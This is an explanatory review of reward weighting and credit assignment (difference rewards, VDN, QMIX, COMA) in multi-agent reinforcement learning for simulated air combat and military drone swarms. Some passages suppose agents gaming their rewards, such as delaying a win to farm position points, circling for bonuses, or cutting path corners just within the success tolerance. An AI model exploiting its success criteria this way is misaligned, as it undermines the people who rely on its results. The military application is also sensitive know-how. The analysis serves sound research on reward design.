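Selmonaj and colleagues varied their reward and measured what changed. Most recent studies of air combat and drone swarms instead give one set of weights and report how well the trained agents perform. Each weight multiplies one term of the reward, but how much of one outcome an agent will give up for another also depends on how large each term is, how often the agent receives it and how heavily training discounts the future. A weight of 0.4 on good position and 0.3 on winning therefore doesn't necessarily mean that position matters slightly more.

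### A weight of 0.3 that is worth 300 points

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat*, trained pairs of simulated fighters to fight other pairs with missiles beyond visual range. The teams start near opposite ends of a 200 km by 100 km area, and each aircraft carries four missiles. A team wins by destroying both opponents, or by having more aircraft left after 15 minutes. The policy chooses among ten orders, such as turning, climbing or launching a missile, and separate flight-control software carries them out.

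At each step the reward is

r = 0.3 × result + 0.4 × advantage + 0.3 × threat

| Term | Formula | When it applies | Largest size after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | +1,000 for a win, −1,000 for a defeat, 0 for a draw | Once, at the end | 300 |
| Advantage | (1 − θ/π) · e^(−d/D) | Every step | 0.4 |
| Threat | −e^(−m/S) | Every step with a missile approaching | 0.3 |

Here θ is the angle between the aircraft's direction of flight and the line to the nearest enemy, d is the distance to that enemy, and m is the distance to the missile. The fixed distances D and S set how quickly the two terms fade.

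The result and threat terms have the same weight, but a win counts as much as 1,000 steps with a missile at point-blank range. The advantage term has the largest weight, but a win counts as much as 750 steps in perfect position. Li and colleagues could have scored the result as +1 or −1 and given it a weight of 300. Training would have been identical, but a reader judging by the weights would have concluded that the result mattered most, rather than advantage.

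Even 750 steps is too low for any real fight, because that figure assumes the aircraft points straight at its enemy from zero distance. At distance D, an aircraft pointing straight at its enemy earns 0.147 points per step and needs about 2,040 steps to match a win. *Light Aircraft Game* (2025), an analysis of agents trained in an open air-combat simulator, describes a similar gap in scale. A kill earns 200 points and being shot down loses 200, while each penalty for unsafe flying is between 0 and −1.

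Discounting also changes the comparison. Li and colleagues don't report their discount factor or step length, so the table below covers a range of common values. The last column is for an aircraft that holds perfect position and then wins. It gives the number of steps after which the total position reward exceeds the reward for winning, with both discounted to the start.

| Discount factor | Perfect position held forever | Steps worth a win now | Steps that outweigh the win after them |
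|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | Unlimited | 750 | 750 |
| 0.999 | 400 points | 1,386 | 559 |
| 0.99 | 40 points | No number is enough | 213 |
| 0.95 | 8 points | No number is enough | 71 |

The discount factor also determines whether an aircraft gains by delaying a win. Waiting one step lowers the win's discounted value by 300 × (1 − γ) points and earns at most 0.4. With γ = 0.99 the loss is 3 points, so the aircraft should finish the fight. The loss falls to 0.3 with γ = 0.999, and an aircraft in nearly perfect position does better to keep chasing. Potential-based shaping would remove the incentive to delay.

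The position reward also affects how much risk is worth taking. Suppose that each step lasts one second and that an aircraft can earn an average of 0.15 points per step throughout a drawn 15-minute fight. Without discounting, it collects 135 points. An immediate attack that ends in either a win or a defeat has an expected return of 600p − 300, where p is the chance of winning, so it beats the draw only if p exceeds 72.5%. With the same weights but γ = 0.99, the draw is worth only 15 points and the threshold falls to 52.5%.

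The reward has no penalty for losing an aircraft, though a commander would want one. A team that wins with one survivor gets the same 300 points as a team that wins with two. Losing an aircraft affects the total reward only if it changes the result or ends the position rewards the aircraft might have earned later.

### What the air-combat study tested

Li and colleagues focused mainly on their training method, which combines multi-agent PPO with evolutionary search. Every 20 episodes, the algorithm creates five altered copies of the policy and tests each in ten fights. It blends the best copy into the main policy if that copy's average team return is more than 5 points higher than the main policy's. Ignoring discounting, 5 points is the reward for 12.5 steps of perfect position, shared between two aircraft. A copy can therefore qualify by pointing at the enemy more steadily, even if it doesn't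 win more often.

The policy's win rate settled at about 90% after 1,000 of the 2,500 training episodes, against opponents that became harder as the policy improved. The policy also beat those trained with four other algorithms in matches of 1,000 fights each. In a recorded fight, the aircraft first evaded missiles, then turned back towards the enemy and fired at close range. That sequence is consistent with almost any reward for winning, including the one used here.

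The ablation removed the evolutionary search, the reuse of past fights and the graded opponents, one at a time. Li and colleagues write that they chose the reward weights empirically and kept them fixed in all experiments. The results therefore support the training method but don't show whether weights of 0.2 or 0.6 on advantage would have produced different tactics. As in the Swiss study, the win rates don't show the winners' own losses. Neither does the 85% win rate that *Dogfight Simulation of Autonomous Swarm UAVs Based on Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Comertler, Bora and Cetin, 2026) reports for drones trained on a composite reward against a hand-written opponent.

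### A Dutch comparison in which the weights did work as prices

Weights come much closer to exchange rates when every term has the same range and the agent receives each one once. An older reward from the Netherlands' National Aerospace Laboratory had both properties. Toubman, Roessingh and colleagues compared it with two alternatives in *Rewarding Air Combat Behavior in Training Simulations* (2015), using two simulated fighters against one. They wanted to improve the computer-controlled opponents and allies that pilots train with.

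Their agents learned by dynamic scripting. For each fight, the program assembles a script from ready-made rules such as "if an enemy is within 80 km, fire a missile", and it then raises the odds of choosing rules that appeared in successful scripts. The three rewards were:

- **Win or loss:** 1 for a win and 0 for a loss.
- **Domain knowledge:** three quarters for winning, one eighth for the duration of the fight and one eighth for the use of missiles.
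- **Probability of kill:** a reward for each missile according to its chance of hitting, whether or not it would have hit.

In the domain-knowledge reward, a win is worth six times the largest possible difference in missile use. A losing team can score at most a quarter of a point, so it can never outscore a winner. Oddly, as Toubman and colleagues describe it, the duration score is the time taken divided by the time allowed, which would favour slow wins.

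The probability-of-kill reward is meant to reduce the effect of luck. A reward based only on results favors a poor shot that happens to hit over a good one that misses. In the simulation, a missile's chance of hitting falls linearly with the distance flown, from 100% at 0 km to zero at 80 km. The first missile to arrive earns a reward equal to its chance of hitting, and each later one earns its own chance multiplied by what remains of the one point available. If the first missile flew 20 km, it earns 0.75. A second that flew 40 km earns half of the remaining 0.25, or 0.125.

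Toubman and colleagues ran 150 learning runs for each reward against each of four enemy tactics. A run lasted 100 fights, or 300 against the two tactics that took longer to learn. The table gives the advantage of the probability-of-kill reward in fights won, once learning had levelled off:

| Enemy tactic | Over domain knowledge | Over win or loss |
|---|---|---|
| Default patrol | 10.0% | 10.9% |
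| Evading missiles | 18.1% | 15.0% |
| Firing only at close range | 19.4% | 12.4% |
| Random mixture | 15.1% | 11.0% |

Against three of the four tactics, the domain-knowledge reward did worse than a reward for wins alone. Toubman and colleagues suggest that its parts are hard to weight against each other. The comparison was somewhat unfair, however, because they counted only wins. Agents that are also rewarded for saving missiles may give up some wins to do so, and the study did not report missile use. Clear weights show the intended trade-off, but checking whether the agents made it requires measuring both wins and missile use.

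### Five weights for a navigating swarm

In *RALLY*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a swarm, usually of eight drones, to cover target areas in groups while avoiding obstacles and a pursuer. The reward weights are 15 for keeping formation, 4 for navigation, 10 for covering targets, 100 for evading the pursuer and 100 for avoiding collisions. The paper doesn't explain these values. Its experiments vary the number of drones, the layout of targets, the roles drones can take and the size of the language model that helps direct them, but not the reward weights.

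They took the definitions of the five terms from their group's earlier work, Xiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Decentralized Consensus Inference-based Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Constrained UAV Pursuit-Evasion Game*. That study reports how much each term contributed to the return of its target-choosing policy, which very few studies do. Here are the figures for its own method and for a standard one:

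| Term | Weight | Standard method | Xiang and colleagues' method | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covering targets | 10 | 54.3 | 107.4 | 53.0 |
| Navigation | 0.1 | −335.0 | −327.3 | 7.7 |
| Evasion | 100 | −116.7 | −61.7 | 55.0 |
| Total | | −397.3 | −281.6 | 115.7 |

The navigation term has the smallest weight but makes by far the largest contribution to the reward, because it adds up the distances from every drone to every target, whereas the evasion penalty applies only to drones within 2 metres of the pursuer. Before weighting, the navigation total is about 5,300 times the evasion total.

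A term's share of the return is also a poor guide to its influence on training, which depends on how much different behaviour would change the term. Navigation accounts for less than 7% of the improvement between the two methods, probably because the drones cannot be at both targets at once, which makes much of the distance unavoidable. Designers can at least record each term's contribution easily. *BVR Sim* (2026), an open air-combat simulator, includes a tool that reports each weighted term separately.

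The formulas give some exchange rates between reward and penalty. A group of three drones at a fresh target earns 30 points per step. The evasion penalty is 100 points for each metre that a drone is inside the 2-metre limit, so one drone 1.7 metres from the pursuer cancels the whole group's reward. For a group of eight, which earns 80 points, the break-even distance is 1.2 metres. A target's value falls while drones cover it, so these rates change during the mission. Three drones halve the value in about 56 steps, and one drone 1.85 metres from the pursuer then cancels their reward.

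Xiang and colleagues tried different weights on collisions when they trained the drones to fly in formation. A small weight led to good formations with frequent collisions, and a large one led to poor formations. They solved this with a different training process rather than with a better weight. They trained one set of networks without obstacles and another with them, merged the parts responsible for formation and for avoidance, and trained the result further. They also tested a cautious version in which the policy receives a distance of 0.2 metres whenever a sensor detects an obstacle, however far away the obstacle is.

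| Version, with eight drones | Time in formation | Collision probability | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with obstacles from the start | 0.1 s | 2.56% | −266.9 |
| Merged and trained further | 41.5 s | 1.14% | −106.9 |
| Merged, with cautious sensor readings | 20.3 s | 0.62% | −72.6 |

Xiang and colleagues list a single set of weights (15, 4 and 100) for this task, yet the versions balance formation and safety very differently. The cautious version earned the highest reward, but they used the middle one in their later experiments because it kept formation better, so their reward did not match their preference. They recommended the cautious version as a backup among dense obstacles.

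In RALLY, the reward weights affect the drones' behaviour even less directly. A language model chooses each drone's target by following written instructions. The reward trains a smaller network that gives each drone one of three roles, from leading to following. It also helps select the examples used to train the language model. The instructions also set priorities. For example, they define the pursuer as a threat within 3 metres, while the penalty inherited from Xiang and colleagues begins at 2 metres. An operator could read and edit these instructions, which most trained policies don't allow, but they don't contain the role network's priorities.

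RALLY also uses a set of weights whose relative sizes have no effect. Wang and colleagues select training examples with four checks, weighted 0.45, 0.25, 0.2 and 0.1, and keep an example if its score is at least 1. Because the weights add up to exactly 1, an example must pass all four checks, and any other positive weights with the same sum would select the same examples.

RALLY earned a higher average reward across 30 test episodes than three other methods, including Xiang and colleagues'. The combined reward does not show whether the swarm covered more targets or had fewer close encounters with the pursuer.

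### Weights that move during training

Li and colleagues at least used the same weights from start to finish. In Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Collaborative UAV Relay Networks under Jamming Atatcks*, the weights change as the agents learn. Five simulated drones relay data between five pairs of ground vehicles while two fixed jammers interfere. The team reward is

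R = w₁ × data rate + w₂ × cooperation − w₃ × collision risk − w₄ × flight energy

The cooperation term rewards an even workload and good spacing. During training, the weights shift from safety towards performance, so that the drones learn to keep apart before they focus on carrying more data.

Nguyen and colleagues call the mechanism that moves the weights homeostatic control, which means holding a quantity near a chosen level, as a thermostat does. They give no equation for it. A simple controller of this type would update the collision weight as follows:

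new w₃ = old w₃ + k × (measured collision risk − permitted collision risk)

Suppose k is 10 and the permitted risk is 0.02. If the measured risk is 0.05, the weight rises by 0.3. Once the drones have learned to keep apart and the risk drops to 0.01, the weight falls by 0.1 at each update, and the data rate matters relatively more. The weight thus adjusts to keep the swarm near the permitted risk. A commander might find this easier to use than a fixed weight, since a permitted level of risk has a plain meaning. According to the study's list of settings, the mechanism starts only after 80% of training, so it runs for the last 240,000 of 1.2 million steps.

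Nguyen and colleagues did not print the final weights, but even those would not describe the final policy, because the algorithm stores past experience with the reward calculated at the time and learns from it again later. For example, a step with 10 units of data and 2 units of collision risk has a reward of 0 with weights of 1 and 5, and a reward of 6 with weights of 1 and 2. After the weights change, the memory can hold both values for the same kind of event. The algorithm also replays surprising experiences more often, so it may return repeatedly to old rewards that conflict with the new weights.

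Each drone also learns from an individual reward, with separate weights for its own data rate, the number of users assigned to it and the shared collision penalty. Training adds this reward to a scaled measure of how much better the team did than expected. A collision therefore counts twice, and the controller changes only one of the two amounts. Habits the policy learned under the early weights also persist until later training changes them.

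The drones finished with almost no collision penalty, partly because of a safety mask, a separate rule that blocks actions about to cause a collision. The hand-written controllers in the comparison had the same mask and did slightly worse. Nguyen and colleagues report a data-rate gain of about 50% in their summary, but gains of more than 150% and nearly 200% in their discussion. All the results come from one training run with one random seed.

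During that run, the drones first moved away from the jammers and later moved closer to them, which also brought them nearer to the ground vehicles. Nguyen and colleagues interpret this as learned foresight, with the drones accepting interference to get better links. The changing weights could also have caused it directly, if the drones began moving closer when data rate began to count for more. Repeating the run with fixed weights would help separate the two explanations.

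### Rewards written by language models

Several groups now use a language model for some of the trial and error in choosing weights. Much of this work follows NVIDIA's EUREKA, which gives a language model the simulator's code, has it write a batch of reward functions, trains an agent on each, and has the model improve the best one. According to *The End of Reward Engineering* (2026), EUREKA's rewards outperformed those written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated robotics tasks, with an average improvement of 52%. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) points out that EUREKA cannot define good performance. For a combat swarm, someone must still decide how many drone losses a target justifies.

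This is a minor problem where drones have a single clear goal. *Large Language Model-enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Low-Altitude Economy Networking* (2025) describes a drone that supplies power to ground sensors and collects their data. A language model extended the hand-written reward with a bonus for staying near the centre of the sensors. *Tutorial on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Wireless Networks* (2025) reports that this kind of reward led to lower and steadier energy use with two training algorithms. Energy use is a sensible test here because it would reveal a drone that collected the position bonus but wasted power.

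Air combat has no such simple measure. The survey *Recent Advances in Transformer and Large Language Models for UAV Applications* (2025) describes a study in which a fine-tuned language model, ChatGLM2-6B, shaped the rewards for simulated missile fights. The agents won 70% of two-against-two fights. According to the survey, the method depended on the quality of its training data and covered only fights with one or two aircraft per side.

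Khan, Yaqoot and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticRL*, automated more of the process and flew the results on a real drone. GPT-5.5 receives a description and a picture of the task and writes a reward function. After PPO has trained a policy on it, the model receives a report on collisions, landing accuracy and other failures, and revises the reward. People still define the observations, the safety limits and the conditions that end an episode. The success rates in simulation show how much the report matters:

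| Version | Follow a path | Fly through a moving gate | Avoid obstacles and land | Cross a barrier and land | Fly in a circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reward, no examples | 0% | 80% | 63% | 0% | 55% |
| First reward, with examples | 48% | 74% | 88% | 72% | 98% |
| Without failure analysis | 50% | 61% | 60% | 52% | 62% |
| Full system | 95% | 100% | 96% | 93% | 98% |

Without an analysis of the failures, the system did worse than a first attempt with good examples on four of the five tasks. The full system succeeded in 91% of real flights overall, and in 82% for obstacle avoidance and 89% for crossing the barrier. Khan and colleagues report ten real flights per task, which could only give per-task success rates in multiples of 10%, so the exact figures are doubtful.

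They name reward exploitation as a danger of poor reward design but did not test for it separately. Their procedure gives some protection because they judge a policy by whether it completes the task, not by its return, so a drone that circles a target to collect a bonus would fail. But they use the success rate both to select the best reward and as their main result, so a policy that exploits the definition of success would pass. For example, a path-following flight succeeds if it stays within 10% of the reference path, so a drone that cut every corner by 9% would have a perfect success rate. The real flights are a better check on whether policies exploit the simulator.

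In *From Ideal Motion to Flight-Executable Communications* (2026), a language model develops shared and individual rewards for several drones that provide a wireless network. The system examines the swarm's overall performance and compares each drone's reward with its contribution. The first reward improved the network's efficiency, so it would have passed a test of overall performance alone. The comparison showed that the individual rewards poorly reflected the drones' contributions, and an automatic checker found an error in the reward's logic.

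## Rewarding the team or the individual drone

A team's success seldom shows how much each drone contributed, so a designer needs another way to measure a drone's contribution before comparing it with the drone's reward. If one drone jams a missile site's radar while two others attack, and one of the attackers destroys the site, the designer has to decide which of the three to reward. That decision affects which drones learn to do anything useful and which jobs no drone learns to do.

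### Why a team reward can leave a drone idle

Under a team reward, no drone can gain at the team's expense, but each drone's reward also depends on what the others did. If the drones' contributions vary independently and by similar amounts, a drone's teammates account for half of the variation in its reward in a team of two, and 96% in a team of 26. A drone that makes a pointless turn just as a teammate destroys a target is rewarded as if the turn had destroyed it.

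*Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) explains how an agent can become lazy when its teammate becomes useful first and its own practice then gets in the teammate's way. The paper's example is a two-player soccer team in which one player shoots better. When the weaker player shoots, the team usually does worse, so the weaker player learns not to shoot. The same can happen with drones. If one drone destroys 8 of every 10 targets it attacks and its teammate only 2, each target the teammate attacks in the better drone's place lowers the team's expected score by 0.6 targets. Training then discourages the teammate's attacks before it has had enough practice to improve.

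The word "lazy" is a little misleading, because the idle drone would receive more reward if it learned to contribute. It is stuck in a local optimum, much like RAND's circling aircraft. Free riding in the ordinary sense, where a drone does better by leaving the work to others, requires a penalty that falls on that drone alone, such as one for being shot down.

One remedy is for all the drones to share a network, so that each can use what the others learn. In a grid game where two players fetch objects through a narrow corridor, Sunehag and colleagues found a lazy agent when the players had separate networks. Players sharing a network that also received each player's role learned the game perfectly. Sharing worked less well in a game where one player's rewards were ten times as large as the other's.

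### What individual rewards leave undone

Individual rewards remove most of the noise, but they can make drones work against each other. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, demonstrated this with a problem in which 168 agents each choose one night a week to go to a bar. A night with y guests is worth y·e^(−y/6), which is highest with six guests and falls towards zero as the bar fills up. Drones that crowd around a target and get in each other's way face much the same problem.

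There are far too many agents for all seven nights to go well. The best arrangement puts six agents on each of six nights and the other 132 on the seventh, which is overcrowded. This arrangement doesn't last if the agents on each night split its value equally. An agent on the overcrowded night earns almost nothing, but it would earn 0.31 by moving to a night with six agents. Its arrival would lower that night's total from 2.21 to 2.18, which hardly affects its own share. The others learn to move too, and all seven nights end up overcrowded.

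Individual rewards also give agents little reason to support their teammates. In another of Sunehag and colleagues' games, a wall of lemons separates two players from some apples. The team gains 10 points when the first player eats an apple and loses 10 when it eats a lemon, but only 1 point is gained or lost when the second player does so. The second player should therefore eat the lemons in the way and leave the apples to its teammate. If each player received only the points from its own eating, the second would lose a point for every lemon and have good reason to take the apples. Decoys and jammers are in the second player's position. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2017) notes that individual rewards often fail to encourage agents to sacrifice themselves for the team.

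### The difference reward

Wolpert and Tumer's solution is to reward each agent for the difference it made:

Dᵢ = G(what everyone did) − G(the same, without agent i)

A difference reward gives each agent the team's score, G, minus the score the team would have had without that agent's contribution. To calculate the second score, designers can remove the agent altogether or replace its action with a default, such as hovering. Wolpert and colleagues called this reward the "wonderful life" utility, after the Frank Capra film whose hero sees the world as it would be if he had never existed.

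Suppose three drones face two targets, A worth 10 and B worth 4, and every attack succeeds. Drone 1 attacks A, drone 2 attacks B, and drone 3 duplicates drone 2's attack.

| Drone | Team reward | Equal share of each target | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, attacks A | 14 | 10 | 14 − 4 = 10 |
| 2, attacks B | 14 | 2 | 14 − 14 = 0 |
| 3, also attacks B | 14 | 2 | 14 − 14 = 0 |

Drones 2 and 3 each earn zero because the other would have destroyed B alone. This holds even if drone 2 chose B first. If either drone leaves, the other's reward rises to 4. The rewards are zero only if attacks are certain to succeed. If an attack on B works only 90% of the time, a second one adds 0.36 points to the expected score, and each of the two drones earns that much.

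Now suppose that an attack on A succeeds half the time, or 80% of the time if another drone jams the site's radar. If drone 3 still duplicates the attack on B, the expected team score is 5 + 4 = 9. If drone 3 jams the radar instead, the expected score is 8 + 4 = 12, and its difference reward rises from 0 to 3, matching the team's gain. With equal shares, drone 3 would lose its 2 points for attacking B and earn nothing for jamming.

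The two increases match because the second term of the formula does not depend on what drone 3 does. If the other drones' actions stay the same, an action that raises drone 3's difference reward therefore raises the team's score by the same amount. The choice of default affects how much noise the subtraction removes, but not which action is best at that moment.

Difference rewards need not add up to the team's score. They add up to 10 in the first example, where the team scored 14, and to 15 in the jammer example, where the team scored 12. A drone that earns zero may still be a useful spare, so a commander should not read these numbers as the value of each drone.

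In the bar problem, the difference reward is what holds the good arrangement together. An agent that left the ruined night for one with six guests would receive about −0.03, the amount by which it lowered the total. Wolpert and colleagues compared all three rewards using the same simple learning algorithm:

| Reward | Total value in a typical run, week 2,000 | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Equal share | 3.25 | Got worse over time |
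| Team reward | 6.01 | Reached the best total after about 6,500 weeks |
| Difference reward | 13.05 | Reached it more than 30 times faster |

The team reward worked well with few agents and got worse as the number grew. The difference reward was hardly affected.

### Difference rewards for drones and firefighters

In some tasks the comparison costs almost nothing to calculate. Valianti, Malialis and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Search and Track of Rogue Drones using Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, trained small teams to find and follow two intruding drones over a 50-metre square. The team scores a point for each intruder within 5 metres of at least one pursuer, so a pursuer's difference reward is the number of intruders that only it can see. They expressed each team's score as a share of the best possible score for a planner that knows the intruders' paths in advance:

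| Pursuers | Team reward | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64.9% | 72.8% |
| 4 | 80.5% | 94.8% |

The gap grew with team size, as expected from the noise argument, and the drones trained on the difference reward searched the area more effectively. But two pursuers following the same intruder earn nothing for it, so this reward gives them no reason to back each other up in case one loses contact. A commander who wanted backups would have to include them in the team's score.

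More complicated tasks require extra simulation. In *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, Moghaddasi (2026) built a simulator in which four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft fight a spreading fire. At every step, the program reruns the fire without one agent's water or firebreak and credits that agent with the burning it prevented. Both runs use the same random numbers. In a test with separate random numbers, the variance of the credit was 934 times larger and nearly half the credits were negative, even though firefighting never makes a fire worse in this simulator.

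All the agents learned with multi-agent PPO, in eight training runs per reward. The burn score measures how much of the map burned and for how long, so lower is better. The last column shows results for easier fires, in which crews have to refill their water but can start firebreaks from burned ground.

| Reward | Burn score | Burn score with changed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Team reward | 26.6% | 21.2% |
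| Individual reward for work next to the fire | 24.7% | 17.5% |
| Difference reward | 20.9% | 11.3% |

The difference reward did better in every matched pair of runs. The individual reward did worse partly because it gives two agents credit for treating the same cell, and gives agents credit for work beside the fire even when that work saves nothing.

This is the best-controlled of these comparisons, though it concerns firefighting and only two of the eight agents fly. Its difference reward measures an action's effect only one step ahead, so an agent is rewarded immediately for putting water on a burning cell but gets nothing when it digs a firebreak that will stop the flames ten steps later. On one fire that Moghaddasi had chosen in advance, ground crews trained on this reward favoured spraying the flames directly. That worked well there, but the reward would encourage it even where a firebreak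 was the better choice.

When a task needs several agents at once, a drone's reward may not show that a partner would help. If destroying a target takes two simultaneous attacks, a drone that attacks alone earns zero, the same as one that stays away. Moghaddasi describes an existing remedy called D++, which adds imaginary copies of the agent and checks whether the team's score would rise.

### Learning the credit instead of simulating it

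Many researchers prefer to have a neural network estimate each agent's contribution from the team reward. Value-decomposition networks (VDN), the method that Sunehag and colleagues introduced, assume that the team's expected return is a sum:

Q(team) ≈ Q₁ + Q₂ + … + Qₙ

Each Qᵢ depends only on what agent i has observed and on its own action. Training adjusts the Qᵢ values until their sum predicts the team's return. If every agent then picks the action with its own highest value, the sum is also maximized. In the grid games used to test it, VDN did much better than agents that learned separately from the team reward.

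A sum cannot describe duplicated attacks, though. If one target is worth 4 points and either of two drones can destroy it, each attack is worth 4 on its own, but both together are also worth 4, not 8. *QMIX* (2018) allows any combination in which a rise in one agent's value never lowers the team's. That covers this case, but not a version in which each attack also costs 1 point. The team then gets 3 points from one attack and 2 from both, so a drone should attack only if its teammate doesn't. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that QMIX may be unable to represent the true values in such problems.

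Counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients (COMA), from Foerster and colleagues, come closer to the difference reward. During training, a critic with access to the state of the whole battle predicts the team's return for each action a drone could have taken, with its teammates' actions held fixed. The drone's credit is the prediction for the action it took minus the average prediction over all its possible actions, weighted by their probabilities under its policy. Suppose the critic predicts 12 if drone 3 jams and 9 if it duplicates the attack, and each action has a probability of one half. The average is 10.5, so jamming gets a credit of 1.5 and duplicating gets −1.5. COMA requires no extra simulation or default action to calculate this credit.

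The credit each agent receives is only as accurate as the critic that estimates it. In Moghaddasi's fire simulator, agents trained with a COMA-style critic had a burn score of 27.0%, no better than with the plain team reward. Half of their policies had stopped learning, but agents retrained to avoid this still did no better. Four of the critics predicted the team's return very well, yet their credits for individual actions were 9 to 42 times too large. They also ranked the 20 possible actions almost identically for hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft. A critic can use the state of a fire to predict how it will develop without learning what any one agent contributes.

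Teams do not always need credit-assignment methods. *Avalon-M1* (2026) cites earlier work in which agents that shared a network and learned from the team reward alone did as well as agents trained with these methods on benchmarks based on the video game StarCraft.

### Two fighters and 26 inspection drones

Two papers seem to give opposite advice. *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama, 2026) recommends a team reward for air combat. *Scaling up Energy-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Mission-Oriented Drone Networks* (Li and Li, 2026) recommends individual rewards for drones that split inspection work among themselves.

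| | Dantas and colleagues | Li and Li |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Two F-16s against two, beyond visual range | Inspect sites such as wind turbines and keep enough battery to return |
| Learning agents | 1 or 2 | 2 to 26 |
| Reward | Average angular advantage over all pairs of opponents, plus a speed term | Work completed by the drone's own action, plus a battery bonus at the end |
| Compared with | Three other training algorithms, same reward | Their own earlier team reward |
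| Main result | Pilots recognised cooperative tactics | Nearly 100% of missions completed on larger maps, where the team reward failed |

In the air-combat study, the main part of the reward averages the following over every pair of opposing aircraft:

(angle between the enemy's nose and us − angle between our nose and the enemy) / 180°

The first term gives a pair of opposing aircraft +1 when the learning team's aircraft points straight at an enemy flying directly away. The second term rewards having the speed to exploit a good angle on the nearest enemy. Neither term depends on kills or losses.

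Averaging rewards over the team rewards agents for helping a teammate. Suppose an enemy flies towards one fighter, which faces it, while a second fighter follows directly behind the enemy. The first fighter's position scores 0 and the second's scores +1. Under individual rewards, the first fighter would receive nothing for holding the enemy's attention and would do better to look for a position of its own. Under the team reward, both fighters receive the average of 0.5.

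Dantas and colleagues trained each algorithm five times, and PPO earned the highest reward. Brazilian Air Force pilots watched recordings of the PPO agents and identified mutual support and coordinated manoeuvres, which the programmers had not scripted. The reward may not be the only cause of this cooperation, because the two aircraft also shared one policy and an observation of the whole scene, which would make coordination easier under any reward. The learned policy flew only the engagement, as part of a hand-written behaviour tree, and the opponents followed fixed rules. The published results cover reward, episode length and training time, so they do not show how many aircraft the cooperation saved.

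Li and Li tested their inspection drones on grids of 25 to 64 points, with as many drones as tasks. Each task takes up to five steps of work, and several drones can work on it at once. The drones act in turn within each time step, and each drone's reward is the reduction in the team's remaining work measured immediately after it acts. This individual reward is close to a difference reward with "do nothing" as the default. If two drones try to do the last step of a task, the first earns 1 point and the second earns 0.

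On the smallest grid, both kinds of reward had similar success rates, but the drones with individual rewards finished sooner. As the grid grew and the number of drones rose from 10 to 26, the success rate fell sharply with the team reward but stayed near 100% with individual rewards. Li and Li attribute this difference to the noise in a shared reward.

The success rate is an easy test, however, because even drones acting at random would probably finish most missions within the 600-step limit. If 26 drones were spread evenly over 64 points and chose randomly among their ten actions, each task would get a step of work about every 25 steps, so a five-step task would take roughly 120 steps. The drones trained with the team reward took close to 600, which suggests that training had made them worse than random. That looks more like a collapse in learning than mild confusion about which drone earned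 the reward, although noisy rewards could have caused the collapse.

Both papers can be right, because their tasks pose different credit-assignment problems. In the air-combat task, the team reward is not very noisy because there are only two aircraft, and it changes with every turn that either one makes. The best move for one fighter also depends heavily on where the other is. In the inspection task, the team's output is the sum of each drone's work. A drone that takes over a teammate's task wastes some travel but does no other harm, so an individual reward loses little by leaving out cooperation. A team reward is also much noisier with 26 drones.

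Neither group properly tested the other's advice. Dantas and colleagues tried individual rewards only in informal tests, where the aircraft pursued conflicting goals and left their formation uncovered. Li and Li compared their reward with a team reward from an earlier paper, so the two rewards may have differed in more than who received them.

Designers can also build coordination into an individual reward. *A Learning Framework For Cooperative Collision Avoidance of UAV Swarms* (Huang, Zhang and Huang, 2025) rewards each drone for following a contour line on a shared map whose peaks are obstacles. Contour lines never cross, so drones on different lines stay apart, and there is no need to work out which drone deserves credit for avoiding a collision. The designers must already know what good coordination looks like, which is easier for avoiding obstacles than for fighting.

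Other air-combat researchers combine the two kinds of reward. In *DRG-MAPPO* (2026), the whole team shares the rewards for kills, losses and the final result, while each aircraft earns its own points for good position and avoiding threats. The paper reports that aircraft learned to concentrate their fire on one opponent without an explicit reward for it, and credits the network's design and an extra training task on target priority. The individual rewards may also have helped, because each aircraft earns points for facing its nearest enemy, and two aircraft flying close together often have the same nearest enemy.

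### Free riding and target stealing in trained teams

There is little direct evidence that drones in trained teams become lazy or compete over targets. The Swiss air-combat study's test of shared rewards suggested that one agent might be lazy, but did not establish whether it was. The clearest examples of lazy agents come from Sunehag and colleagues' grid games. For drones competing over targets, the closest to an observation is Dantas and colleagues' remark about conflicting goals.

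Some published rewards make free riding worthwhile in principle. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gavin and Bronz, 2026) gives every pursuer 10 points when any of them catches the target. A pursuer loses 10 points for hitting a teammate, and at each step it loses 0.001 points for every metre between its net and the target. If it stays 10 metres further back for 100 steps, it therefore loses 1 point, the same as the expected penalty from a 10% risk of hitting a teammate. A pursuer that would hardly improve the team's chances scores better by keeping out of the way, which may also be best for the team. Gavin and Bronz saw the pursuers cooperate, but they mainly measured catch rate, time to catch and crashes, which would not reveal a drone that contributed little.

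Li and Li's battery bonus also gives drones a weak incentive to leave work to others. Each step of work earns 1 point and uses 7 of the battery's 1,800 units. If travel is ignored, a drone would gain by resting only if a full battery at the end of the mission were worth more than about 257 points.

Researchers could look for both behaviours by saving a moment in the simulation and replaying it with one agent acting differently, as Moghaddasi did to grade critics. If removing a drone hardly ever changes the result, the drone is either idle or duplicating a teammate's work, and its flight path should show which. Testers would also need to remove drones in pairs, because when two drones always attack the same target, the target survives only if both are removed.

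## Learned target priorities in defence against drone swarms

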